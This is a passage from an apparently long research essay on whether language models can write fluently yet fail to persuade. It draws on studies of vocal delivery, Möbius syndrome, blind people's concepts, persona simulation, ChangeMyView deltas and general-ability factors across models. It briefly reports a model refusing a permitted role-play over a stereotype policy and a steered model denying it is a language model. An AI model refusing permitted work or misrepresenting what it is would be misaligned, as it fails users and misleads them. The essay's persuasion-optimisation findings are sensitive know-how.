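After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions agreed about 5 points more that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no clear effect a month later. So versions of a model that write about equally coherently can influence people differently. But the vector mixed emotion with claims about the model's own life, and those claims alone could have changed people's beliefs about AI. Some participants spent the month discussing British policy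 with the model, but Kirk and colleagues don't report whether anyone's views on policy changed.

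## Embodiment, voice and face

Language models also lack a body. Whether that matters depends on what a body does for social skill, and "embodiment" conflates at least three answers. Bodies send signals through the voice, face, gestures and timing. People may also use their own bodies to understand others, by faintly imitating an expression and sensing what it feels like. Some psychologists hold that nobody can fully grasp a concept such as "flower" without having seen, smelled or touched one. Lacking a body could badly limit a text model in one of these respects without affecting it in another.

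### Delivery

Some people choose their words well but deliver them badly. In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) measured how much delivery matters when the words stay the same. In their first experiment, 24 people recorded the same positive review of a television twice, once reading normally and once trying to persuade the listener to buy it. Each of 713 listeners heard one recording and rated the television on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.01 after a normal reading and 5.17 after a persuasive one. The difference was similar in a second experiment with 49 speakers and 1,104 listeners, where the averages were 4.78 and 4.98.

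Their third experiment compared voice with wording. The researchers had 45 speakers write their own reviews of a research task and asked some of them to write persuasively. Each speaker then read their review aloud twice, once persuasively and once not. Persuasive delivery raised the average rating from 4.51 to 4.86, while persuasive wording made no significant difference.

This effect is the largest of the three, but it is still modest, at 0.28 standard deviations. If you picked one listener at random from each group, the one who heard the persuasive reading would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if delivery had no effect. The other group heard a normal reading rather than a bad one, so the gap might be larger for a speaker who mumbles.

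Wording may still matter despite this result. In *Change Your Voice, Change Others' Minds*, a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers point out that their speakers were well educated and moderately persuasive even when they made no special effort with their language. The experiments compared two readings by the same person and didn't select articulate people who usually fail to persuade, so they don't show how many such people fail because of delivery.

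Persuasive delivery seems to work by making the speaker sound confident. Speakers who were trying to persuade raised their volume and pitch, varied their volume more and talked faster, but only volume and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes. The delivery persuaded listeners even though they could tell that the speakers were trying to persuade them. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston et al., 2024) found that a falling pitch also makes a speaker sound confident but persuades people only under some conditions.

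Typed conversation removes the voice for people and models alike. If a mumbler and a confident speaker type the same words, the reader sees the same text. Poor vocal delivery therefore can't make a text model unpersuasive, and people who fail to persuade for that reason are not evidence about whether such a model could be fluent and still unpersuasive.

Some of what the voice conveys may survive in text. Timing survives in part, since people type much more slowly than models. Confidence can survive if the writer puts it into words. Van Zant and Berger counted the words expressing certainty in their speakers' scripts and found that people asked to write persuasively used no more of them than the others did. Their wording may have failed to persuade because it didn't sound confident. A developer could tell a model to sound confident, but it would take a separate test to find out whether written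 confidence works as well as a confident voice.

### Models that speak

A model with a synthetic voice or an animated face can fail through poor delivery, as a person can. A flat voice could spoil an argument that would have worked on the page. But a developer can often change the voice without changing the system that chooses the words, which may fix the problem in an afternoon, while a person who mumbles usually needs longer to improve.

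A talking avatar may not be much more persuasive than the same model in a chat window. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These findings don't settle the matter.

Speech also changes what the listener does. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. Students who spoke used more words, repeated themselves more and covered a wider range of ideas than students who typed. A baker who is talking might therefore mention her van without being asked, and the model could use that detail to persuade her. This benefit is a guess, because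 the study examined the structure of the debates rather than persuasion.

Researchers could test this by adapting the 28-day trial described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which people used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive one. The paper is about people's preference for emotional support from AI, but researchers could assign residents to the same three versions and measure their support for the charge on cars. If the expressive voice raised support more than the neutral one, and the model said much the same things in both, delivery would explain the difference.

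### Imitating other people's faces

According to simulation theories, when a person sees a friend frown, her brain prepares the same movement, which helps her work out what he feels. Supporters point out that looking at an expression activates brain areas that control the face, and that interfering with those areas or with the facial muscles can change how well people recognise expressions. If simulation were necessary for reading people, a system without a face would be at a serious disadvantage.

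People with Möbius syndrome provide a test. They are born with a paralysed face, usually on both sides, and so have never been able to copy a smile. Early studies conflict. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* reports that nine children with the syndrome had difficulty recognising emotions in drawn faces and showed weaker bodily reactions to emotional cartoons. In another study, 37 people with the syndrome did about as well as 37 others at naming the emotions in photographs.

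The syndrome often affects vision as well, which makes poor scores hard to interpret. In *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence*, five of the six participants did badly on at least one test of facial expressions and also had trouble with tests of other abilities, such as identifying faces or objects. The sixth had no trouble with those other tests and scored close to average on expressions.

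Good scores might only mean that the tests were too easy to reveal a small impairment. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza, 2020) therefore used five hard tests to compare each of 11 people with the syndrome against 25 highly educated young adults. One test showed an expression for only 150 milliseconds. Others required participants to judge a complex state of mind from the eyes alone or tell genuine smiles from forced ones.

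On all five tests, two of the 11 scored in the normal range, which the researchers defined as no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison group's average. They also tended to mistake one emotion for another in the same ways as the comparison group. Their paralysis was so severe that when they tried to imitate six expressions, other people couldn't tell which was which.

The other nine fell short on at least one test, but this is weaker evidence for simulation than it seems. If scores follow a bell curve, about 20% of healthy people will fall below that cut-off on any one test. If the five tests were unrelated, only about a third of healthy people would pass them all. The real share is probably higher, since people who do well on one such test tend to do well on others, but many people with mobile faces would still fail at least one. Seven of the nine also did as badly or worse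 at recognising faces or emotional voices, so their difficulties went beyond facial expressions.

One person who reads faces normally but can't imitate them is enough to show that reading faces doesn't require imitation, though imitation may still help people who can do it. *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions* cites the experiments that interfere with the brain as support for a causal role. Vannuscorps and colleagues reply that something can influence perception without being necessary for it. For example, seeing a speaker's lips changes what people hear, but people can understand speech without seeing them.

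A text model's inability to imitate faces therefore needn't stop it from understanding people. It usually has no face to read, because it learns of the baker's fear through words. However, the two successful participants had bodies and presumably ordinary feelings, and they could express emotion in their speech, so their results are weak evidence about a system that has never been frightened.

Möbius syndrome also shows why expressing social signals and understanding them should be treated separately. Someone whose face doesn't move may read a colleague perfectly well while the colleague takes her for bored or hostile. That could make an articulate person unpersuasive in a meeting, but the problem would come from her delivery and would disappear if she typed.

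### Concepts without sensory experience

People who have been blind from birth know a good deal about what things look like. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) notes that they know about colour and light, which they can't perceive. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that a brain area involved in understanding verbs responded to words such as "sparkle" in much the same way in blind and sighted people.

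Blind people's knowledge lacks some details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants in a study by Kim and colleagues agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, studied how blind people fill such gaps. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours objects have, including a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual. Blind people's guesses correlated with those of sighted people at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 between sighted people. Blind participants often explained their guesses by what the object was for. One said that storybooks are usually for children and that colours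 catch a child's attention. If they reasoned this way when guessing, they inferred an object's appearance from its purpose without anyone having described it to them.

The researchers also tested a text-only version of GPT-4, now an old model. Its guesses correlated with people's at 0.5, so text contains a lot of the relevant information. When asked to explain its guess about the manual, it wrote that "most I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text. It had never seen a manual, but it had learned how people who have seen them talk about them.

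Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, made a much broader comparison, using ratings of about 4,442 words from people and from four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini). Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. Six covered the senses, and five covered movement, such as how much a person experiences a flower through actions of the torso.

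The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. They found no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six such results on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, improved most over their text-only predecessors on scales related to vision. The newer models differed in other ways too, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

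General scales such as pleasantness probably matter most for persuasion. GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, gave pleasantness ratings that correlated with people's at 0.90. Someone arguing with the baker gains more from knowing that "bill" is unwelcome and "exemption" is a relief than from knowing how either word relates to the torso.

Further training can also supply some of the missing sensory knowledge. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. This raised the correlation between how the model and people organised words by sensation and movement from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses raised it to 0.58 and also improved the model's grasp of movement. But training in a question-and-answer format helped much less,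 so some of the gain may have come from learning how to fill in a rating scale.

A model may also know about sensations without mentioning them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 models differed greatly from people in the properties they gave for abstract concepts. People doing this task tend to mention sensations, feelings and social situations. Yet the researchers found features related to all three inside Google's Gemma models. A model might therefore write a fluent appeal for a homeless shelter without mentioning the cold, even though it could describe it well if asked. That would be a gap in propensity, which a better prompt might close.

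A lack of sensory experience could thus weaken a text model's arguments on some subjects, but there is little evidence that it explains the human dissociation. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that, anecdotally, blind people talk just like sighted people and show no sign of lacking concepts. None of these studies suggests that blind people are less persuasive.

### Learning from live reactions

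Having a body also lets people see how others react to them. A child who tells a joke knows within a second whether it worked, and a canvasser who calls the charge "a small inconvenience" can see the baker's face fall. Over thousands of conversations, people learn which remarks annoy others and which win them over, often from unspoken reactions.

Pretraining text records only some of people's reactions to what others say and write. Forum users answer each other, interviewers publish transcripts, and novelists describe frowns and awkward silences. But a reader who loses interest halfway through an article usually closes the page without writing anything. Some online discussions record whether an argument persuaded anyone, but most writing doesn't. A model could therefore learn more about what a good argument looks like than about which arguments persuade people.

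This is the most plausible way that lacking a body could make a text model fluent but unpersuasive. The body matters here only as a source of information, and a person can lack that information too, like the solicitor who has never faced a jury.

During a conversation, a model gets typed reactions from the other person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with models for an average of seven turns. Conversation with GPT-4o changed their attitudes 41% more than a single written message from it did, a difference of 2.94 percentage points. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%, or 3.60 points. These figures imply that a single message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by a little over 10, so a model could achieve roughly two-thirds of a conversation's effect without seeing any reaction.

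The other third may not come entirely from reading replies, because a conversation also takes longer and leaves room for more arguments. Researchers could separate these effects by having a model send some residents seven messages without seeing their answers. If those residents moved as far as those who had a real conversation, reading replies would have added nothing.

Adjusting to a listener's reaction during a conversation is different from learning from it for later ones. A canvasser who offends a baker may choose her words better at the next shop. A language model's parameters ordinarily stay the same after a chat, so it may repeat the mistake in the next one unless the developer uses the results of such conversations in later training. This training could give the model feedback from more listeners than any canvasser will meet, without showing it any faces.

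## Imitating writers whose skills are uneven

A model could write fluent but unconvincing text without anything inside it resembling an injury, a lack of interest or a bad mood. Suppose a retired teacher sends her local paper elegant letters that never change anyone's mind. She may misread her readers or not care what they think, but a model trained to predict her letters learns only from their words. Given the opening of a new letter, it should continue in the same elegant, unconvincing style.

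The teacher's uneven skills shaped her letters, and the letters helped shape the model. Her dissociation is therefore one of the causes of what the model writes, whatever caused it in her. This is a reply to the argument that human dissociations are weak evidence about models because models lack what causes them in humans.

### Models of many writers

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model sometimes predicts the next word by inferring what the writer of the text probably believes and wants.

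Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. One type of author believed one set of statements, a second type believed another set, and a third believed both, contradictions included. A small neural network learned to predict 10,000 articles, each by a single author, without labels showing who wrote them. About a third of the articles it then produced fitted each type. Partway through an article, its activations revealed the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network with the average activations for the first type, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

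Andreas describes a similar result with real text. In a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, a single neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. Setting that neuron high or low made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

A model might track how persuasive a writer is in the same way, but this is harder to learn because a letter rarely shows whether it convinced its readers, whereas a review shows whether its writer liked the product.

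Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a character. The model starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object may name a different one if the player regenerates its final answer, and the new object will also fit all its earlier answers.

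This description fits base models best. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes that these models tend to drift between voices, while developers train today's assistants to keep a steadier character. Most users therefore encounter only one of the many writers a model could imitate.

### Simulated children

The study closest to this question is *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024), which tested models imitating people who are still acquiring both skills. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now old, played children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. One task was the standard false-belief test, in which a puppet called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a cupboard and his mother moves it to a drawer. In the other, the child finds that a candy box contains pencils and must say what a twin sister will expect to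 find in it.

The researchers measured the child's language by the length of the replies and by their compressed size, since simple, repetitive text shrinks more. Some prompts stated the child's age, while others began with about 100 lines from a real child's conversation and left the model to infer the age.

Both skills generally rose with age, but not at the same pace. The replies became noticeably more complex between the ages of one and two, then levelled off. GPT-4 often gave the right answer about Maxi even when playing a one-year-old, although real children often fail this task at three. One simulated one-year-old answered "Cup-cup! Choco!", which is the right answer in baby talk. The scores leave out irrelevant answers, which were more common at that age, so they somewhat overstate how well the youngest simulated children did.

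So GPT-4 imitated a small child's language better than it imitated a small child's grasp of other minds. Its imitation combined poor language with good social reasoning, which is a dissociation of sorts, but the opposite of the teacher's.

Real children improve at both skills as they grow, so a model that imitated each skill separately would also improve at both when playing older children. The joint rise therefore doesn't show that the skills are linked inside the model. A better test would use characters with uneven skills, such as a talkative six-year-old who fails the Maxi false-belief task. If the model could play that child and also a quiet one who always passes, its personas would show a double dissociation.

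A wrong answer from a persona can also be hard to interpret. In one conversation, the model tried to imitate a two-year-old getting a question wrong, but had the child correctly answer "Cupboard!" It then added a note explaining that a child of this age would get the question wrong.

Later studies suggest that models often struggle to imitate weakness. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken. They told the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would and warned that the pupil might make mistakes. The pupils got about 69% of the questions right, while the models got between 96% and 99%. GPT-5.4 scored 97%, and the more capable models generally imitated the pupils less well. The researchers came closer to the pupils' results by limiting how much of each text the model could use.

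*Embracing Imperfection* (2025) reports that models overestimate weaker pupils and fail to reproduce their mistakes. However, *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) cites a study by Park and others in which models showed graded levels of ability without extra training.

Post-training rewards correct and helpful answers, which may explain some of the difficulty. Milička and colleagues suspect that it made GPT-4 too accurate. Post-training can also block an imitation. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that sometimes refused to play a person with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotypes.

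Few of these studies deal with social skill. One that does, *PHAnToM* (2024), gave models personalities and found that traits such as narcissism and psychopathy changed their theory-of-mind scores more than ordinary traits such as extraversion did. But Milička and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have measured both language and theory of mind in the same personas. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) notes that most research on personas has concerned competent characters, which may be why nobody has tried a persona who is articulate but socially unskilled.

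### A forum that records changed minds

To imitate good and bad persuaders accurately, a model needs text that distinguishes them. One source is ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). Someone posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning, and other users argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers with a delta, the symbol Δ, and explains how and why. Training on these threads therefore gives a model both the arguments and the posters' accounts of which ones changed their views and why.

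In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) compared replies that won a delta with similar replies to the same post that didn't. In one thread, the poster thought that careful drivers should be free to choose their own speed. The reply that didn't win a delta was a tidy numbered list of objections about courts and insurance. The one that did began "They're many issues" and contained the phrase "there own speed", but it described coming up fast behind a slow car on a highway.

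Across thousands of pairs, the winning replies tended to be longer and calmer, and were more likely to include links. They also used different content words from the original post, perhaps because they introduced something the poster hadn't considered. A program that used only the word overlap between post and reply could pick the winner 65% of the time. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused the change of mind. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) found that deltas were more likely when repliers conceded a point or showed empathy, and less likely when they directly refuted the poster or attacked the poster's credibility.

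The forum therefore contains evidence that fluent replies can fail to persuade and clumsy ones can succeed. Models don't seem to have learned all of this. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asked eight models to play the original poster and judge whether a reply had changed their view. Half the replies had won a delta, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The models were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, and GPT-5.5 came closest to the real posters' judgments. People were more likely to reward replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured those that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals.

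This is weak evidence that the models would persuade badly, because judging an argument is different from writing one. The task may also be very hard for anyone but the poster. In a related study, Tan and colleagues found that people did no better than chance at guessing which of two posters would change their mind.

The forum also leaves out much of what a persuader needs to know. Its posters have to accept that they might be wrong, so it contains few people like the residents who have already made up their minds about the charge on cars. A poster who awards no delta may have been unconvinced, stopped reading or simply forgotten. In threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, so an argument can look weak because it came late.

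There is no control group either, and a delta records only that someone reported a change of view that day, which may not last. As late as 2022, *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* described itself as the first study to use the forum's debates to examine effects on people's online behaviour.

### One persona or the whole model

The reply shows that a model could write like the teacher without sharing her limitations. A poor result doesn't show that the model is unable to persuade, because, as with a model that refuses to argue, it may reflect what the model is doing rather than its ability. An actor who plays a hopeless salesman may be an excellent salesman, and may even need to know what customers want to get it wrong so reliably.

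*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about the title of Milička's paper, which it calls a "semantic shortcut". On this view, the limited abilities belong to the simulated children, not to the model simulating them. Shanahan and colleagues add that a model's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all the characters it can play.

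Suppose the city tests one model in three roles and tells every resident that they are talking to an AI. The model raises support for the charge by 2 percentage points as a default assistant, by 1 point when told to write like a council press officer, and by 6 points when told to write like a veteran campaigner. Readers rate the prose equally good in all three roles. The press officer persona writes fluently but barely persuades, so its output shows a dissociation between verbal and social skill. The model as a whole has no such dissociation, because it is six times as persuasive when given the campaigner prompt.

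If the city judges by the default assistant, it could underestimate or overestimate how persuasive the model is in other roles. The assistant's careful, balanced manner might make it less persuasive than the model is when writing as the campaigner. Or its training might make it more persuasive than most of the writers it can imitate, for instance by making it patient and polite.

There is some evidence that a persona changes how persuasive a text sounds. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, found that giving Llama 3 different personas substantially changed the amount of persuasive language it used, even though they had asked it only to paraphrase. They also had three models, all now old, rewrite short texts to sound more or less persuasive. Human judges nearly always agreed that the toned-down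 versions were less persuasive, but agreed less often that the strengthened versions were more persuasive. For comments from ChangeMyView, the judges' choices bore no relation to the instruction to strengthen. These models seem to have been better at making a text sound less persuasive than at making it sound more persuasive. However, the judges rated style, and nobody measured whether the texts changed readers' minds.

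A persona may not last through a long conversation. *Back in Style* (2026) cites findings that models slip back towards the default assistant's voice. Researchers can also change the persona by intervening inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), they steered Llama 3.3 away from its default character, and it then sometimes denied being a language model. The city's results for the campaigner might therefore depend on how long residents talked to it and how the city produced the persona.

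Testing personas gives stronger evidence for an ability than against one. One persuasive persona shows that the model can persuade. If 50 personas fail, the model may be unable to persuade, or the tester may have missed one that works. Milička and colleagues say that any test of a model's ability is also a test of the tester's skill at finding a suitable persona.

Training text could make a whole model fluent but unpersuasive only if it lacked something that every persona needs to persuade. A developer could try to create this gap by leaving out sales letters, speeches and forums like ChangeMyView, but someone else could later train the model on that material. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) drew 1.57 million pairs of more and less persuasive texts from social media, and reports that training on data of this kind made smaller models considerably more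 persuasive on its automated tests.

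## Whether verbal and social scores rise together across models

A single model can imitate both good and bad persuaders, so one persona reveals little about the model as a whole. Another approach is to compare many models. If models that are better with language are always better with people too, a fluent model with little social skill may be hard to build.

In people, most estimates of the correlation between verbal and social skill fall between about 0.2 and 0.4. Models differ from one another for different reasons than people do, so a much higher correlation across models would not necessarily mean that a developer will struggle to separate the two skills.

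### Why scores differ

People vary in their genes, upbringing and interests. A child who spends her afternoons reading novels may grow up with different skills from one who spends them with friends. Models vary mostly in size, training data and post-training. Larger models are usually better at nearly everything, so two skills can rise together across models even if nothing but size connects them.

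Suppose that, across a large group of models, each model's verbal score is the sum of a part that depends on its size and a part specific to verbal skill. Its social score is the sum of the same size-dependent part and a part specific to social skill. All three parts vary independently. Variance measures how widely scores are spread. Size contributes a variance of 4 to both scores, and each specific part contributes 1. Each score then has a variance of 5, of which 4 is shared, so the correlation between the scores is 4/5, or 0.8.

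If the researchers compare only models of equal size, the part that verbal and social scores share is the same for every model. Only the separate parts vary, so the correlation between the scores is zero.

The correlation therefore depends on which models the researchers choose. If the models varied less in size, size might contribute a variance of only 1, and the correlation would be 0.5, even though no model had changed.

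A high correlation between verbal and social scores may also reflect what developers choose to build. Houses with more bedrooms tend to have more bathrooms, but a builder could build one with six bedrooms and one bathroom if someone wanted it. Similarly, existing models may combine verbal and social skill because customers want both.

A developer who wanted only the verbal skill couldn't get it by changing the model's size. In the example, a smaller model would be worse at both understanding people and writing. The developer would have to change something that affects only the social score, perhaps the training data.

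### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, with an average correlation between tests of about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores across many tests.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in models. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates and withdrawn entries, which left 591. On 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, the average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

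Part of the difference from people may come from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired or nervous, so its scores contain less random error, which makes correlations higher. But when Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63. The 12 tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human intelligence test. For example, they did not measure spatial reasoning.

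Later analyses used newer models and harder tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Each benchmark's loading, roughly its correlation with that factor, was between 0.77 and 0.94.

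In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. Krakauer argues that the factor has weakened over time. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the decline to companies beginning to specialise after following much the same recipe.

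The samples are very small, with seven models per period and only four in the most recent, which is too few for a significance test. The claim that the factor has declined is therefore tentative, though all of Krakauer's tests of whether it exists were significant.

### How much of it is size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in models is often just a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions. When the analysis treated size as a separate influence on the models' abilities, the dominant factor disappeared.

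In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and also found that the general factor rose reliably with size. Once they accounted for that factor, size made little difference to scores on most individual benchmarks. The main exception was a broad knowledge test, on which larger models had a further advantage.

Model size may explain only part of the variation in the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so the number of parameters accounts for only about 29% of the variation. But it is an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out how much text the model learned from.

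Krakauer adjusted for release date instead, since newer models tend to be better at everything. This reduced the factor's share from 90% to 77% and the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. Steady improvement over time therefore leaves much of the pattern unexplained. Model size could still explain it, because companies often release large and small models at about the same time.

The models in these samples are also related to one another. Many entries on public leaderboards are modified versions or combinations of a few base models, which is why Hardy and colleagues warn against treating them as independent. A sample of 591 models may therefore contain far fewer than 591 independent observations.

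Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills by removing the general factor and examining the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, which Krakauer takes as a sign that improving some of a model's abilities weakens others.

Much of this result is arithmetic. The factor gave the five tests almost equal weight, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

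The same problem could mislead researchers studying social skill. If they added a social test, removed the general factor and found that social scores fell as verbal scores rose, they might conclude that training for one skill damages the other. They would first need to check whether removing the general factor had produced the pattern.

### What the tests leave out

None of these three analyses of the general factor included a test of social skill. Ilić and Gignac's nearest equivalent was a set of exam questions on marketing, which they combined with questions on computer security and general facts. A model could know marketing terms and still misjudge a customer. None of Krakauer's five main tests was closer to a test of social skill.

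In the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, the nearest equivalent to a test of social skill was τ-Bench, which tests conversational agents. It had a loading of 0.82 on the general factor, so the two shared about 67% of their variation. This is weak evidence that models with more general ability handle conversations better, but a model can complete a task in conversation without understanding the other person well or changing their mind.

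The tests also omit much of verbal skill. Some measure reading comprehension or whether a model follows instructions, but none includes readers' judgments of how well a model writes. A general factor that accounts for 65.6%, 75% or 90% of the variation in such scores therefore cannot show whether models that write well also have good social skills.

Adding different tests could also change the number of factors. Kearns describes an earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and others that found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers had expected with so few models, but the result suggests that skill at predicting text could be partly separate from other abilities.

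Tsvilodub and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between theory of mind and pragmatics scores across 48 models. Both are social skills, so the correlation doesn't show whether either rises with the quality of a model's writing. Differences in model size could also produce a correlation this high.

A few of the larger collections of questions include social items. Kearns's data contain 178 questions about recognising sarcasm. The benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied include MuSR, a set of puzzles based on long stories. In one of its three types of puzzle, the solver must work out where a character would look for an object, much like the test in which Maxi's mother moves his chocolate.

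Hardy and colleagues found that post-training can have opposite effects on different benchmarks. After separating each benchmark's own factor from the general one and adjusting for model size, they found that models set up to follow instructions in a chat scored 1.82 units higher on the instruction-following factor but 1.03 units lower on the MuSR factor. They suggest that training models to follow instructions may slightly impair more flexible reasoning.

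If the impaired reasoning included reasoning about beliefs, this would be a partial dissociation caused by post-training. But the effect on MuSR varied between repeated analyses by about as much as its own size. MuSR also contains murder mysteries and puzzles about assigning people to jobs, so the lower scores may have nothing to do with tracking beliefs. And the study compared models that other people had already trained, which may have differed in other ways.

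A better study would give copies of one base model different post-training. The copies would have the same size and pretraining, so differences in either couldn't make their scores rise together. Researchers could then test whether the copies that improved most at writing also improved most at understanding people.

### Stating a belief and using it

Capable models no longer seem especially weak at written questions about people. Han and colleagues' six models did about as well on social questions as on the other three kinds. But answering a question about what someone believes is easier in one respect than using that belief in a conversation, because the question directs the model to that belief.

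Suppose the baker mentions her van early in a conversation about the charge on cars. If a researcher then asks the model what worries the baker, it may correctly answer that she can't afford the charge on every delivery. Yet when the model resumes the conversation, it may send her three paragraphs about asthma instead of addressing the concern it identified.

To apply what it knows about a person's concern, a model has to recall it without being prompted, predict how the person will react to each possible reply, and choose one that addresses the concern. A mistake at any step could make the reply unpersuasive. Similarly, some autistic adults track a false belief when asked about it but not spontaneously.

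A test that covers only the first step, identifying the concern, will overestimate social skill. Suppose a model correctly names the resident's main concern in 90 of 100 such conversations but addresses it in only 60 of its replies. A written test would score the model at 90%, although residents would have that concern addressed only 60% of the time.

The researchers could then add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to consider the resident's main concern before replying. If the number of suitable replies rose from 60 to 88, the model had the skill but wasn't using it. If it stayed near 60, the model probably can't use the information it has about a person to write a good reply.

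Haznitrama and colleagues found a comparable gap outside the social domain. In one test, adapted from a clinical test of working memory, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens. Each time the model finds a token, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it before. A good player avoids boxes that can't contain anything. People usually have to remember which boxes they have opened, but the models received a full record of their moves at every turn.

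In the hard text version, with 12 boxes and two kinds of token, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored perfectly. Several other models made many avoidable mistakes. Qwen3-VL opened an average of 19 boxes per game that the record in front of it showed could no longer contain a token. Eleven people who took the same test with the record available averaged 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-VL and 0.54 for GLM-4.5V.

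The researchers also gave some models a summary of the current position at every turn. This raised GLM-4.5V's score from 0.54 to 0.85, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell slightly, and the average improvement across eight models wasn't statistically significant. Such summaries may therefore help some models, but not others, apply knowledge they already have.

These models are all from 2025 and now behind the leading ones, and the strongest of them had already closed the gap on this test. The gap in social knowledge may be closing too, but a game with boxes is much simpler than a conversation. The rules determine which boxes are worth opening, and the player immediately sees whether a choice was right. Someone talking to a frightened baker has no such rules to follow, and she may not say what she thought of the reply.

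### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

Psychologists have spent decades checking what their tests measure in people, but a model's score on the same test may mean something different. Kearns approaches this problem through construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Suppose three social tests correlate at 0.8 with one another across models, but also at 0.8 with tests of vocabulary and grammar. The social tests then have convergent validity but not discriminant validity, so their scores don't show that they measure a distinct social skill.

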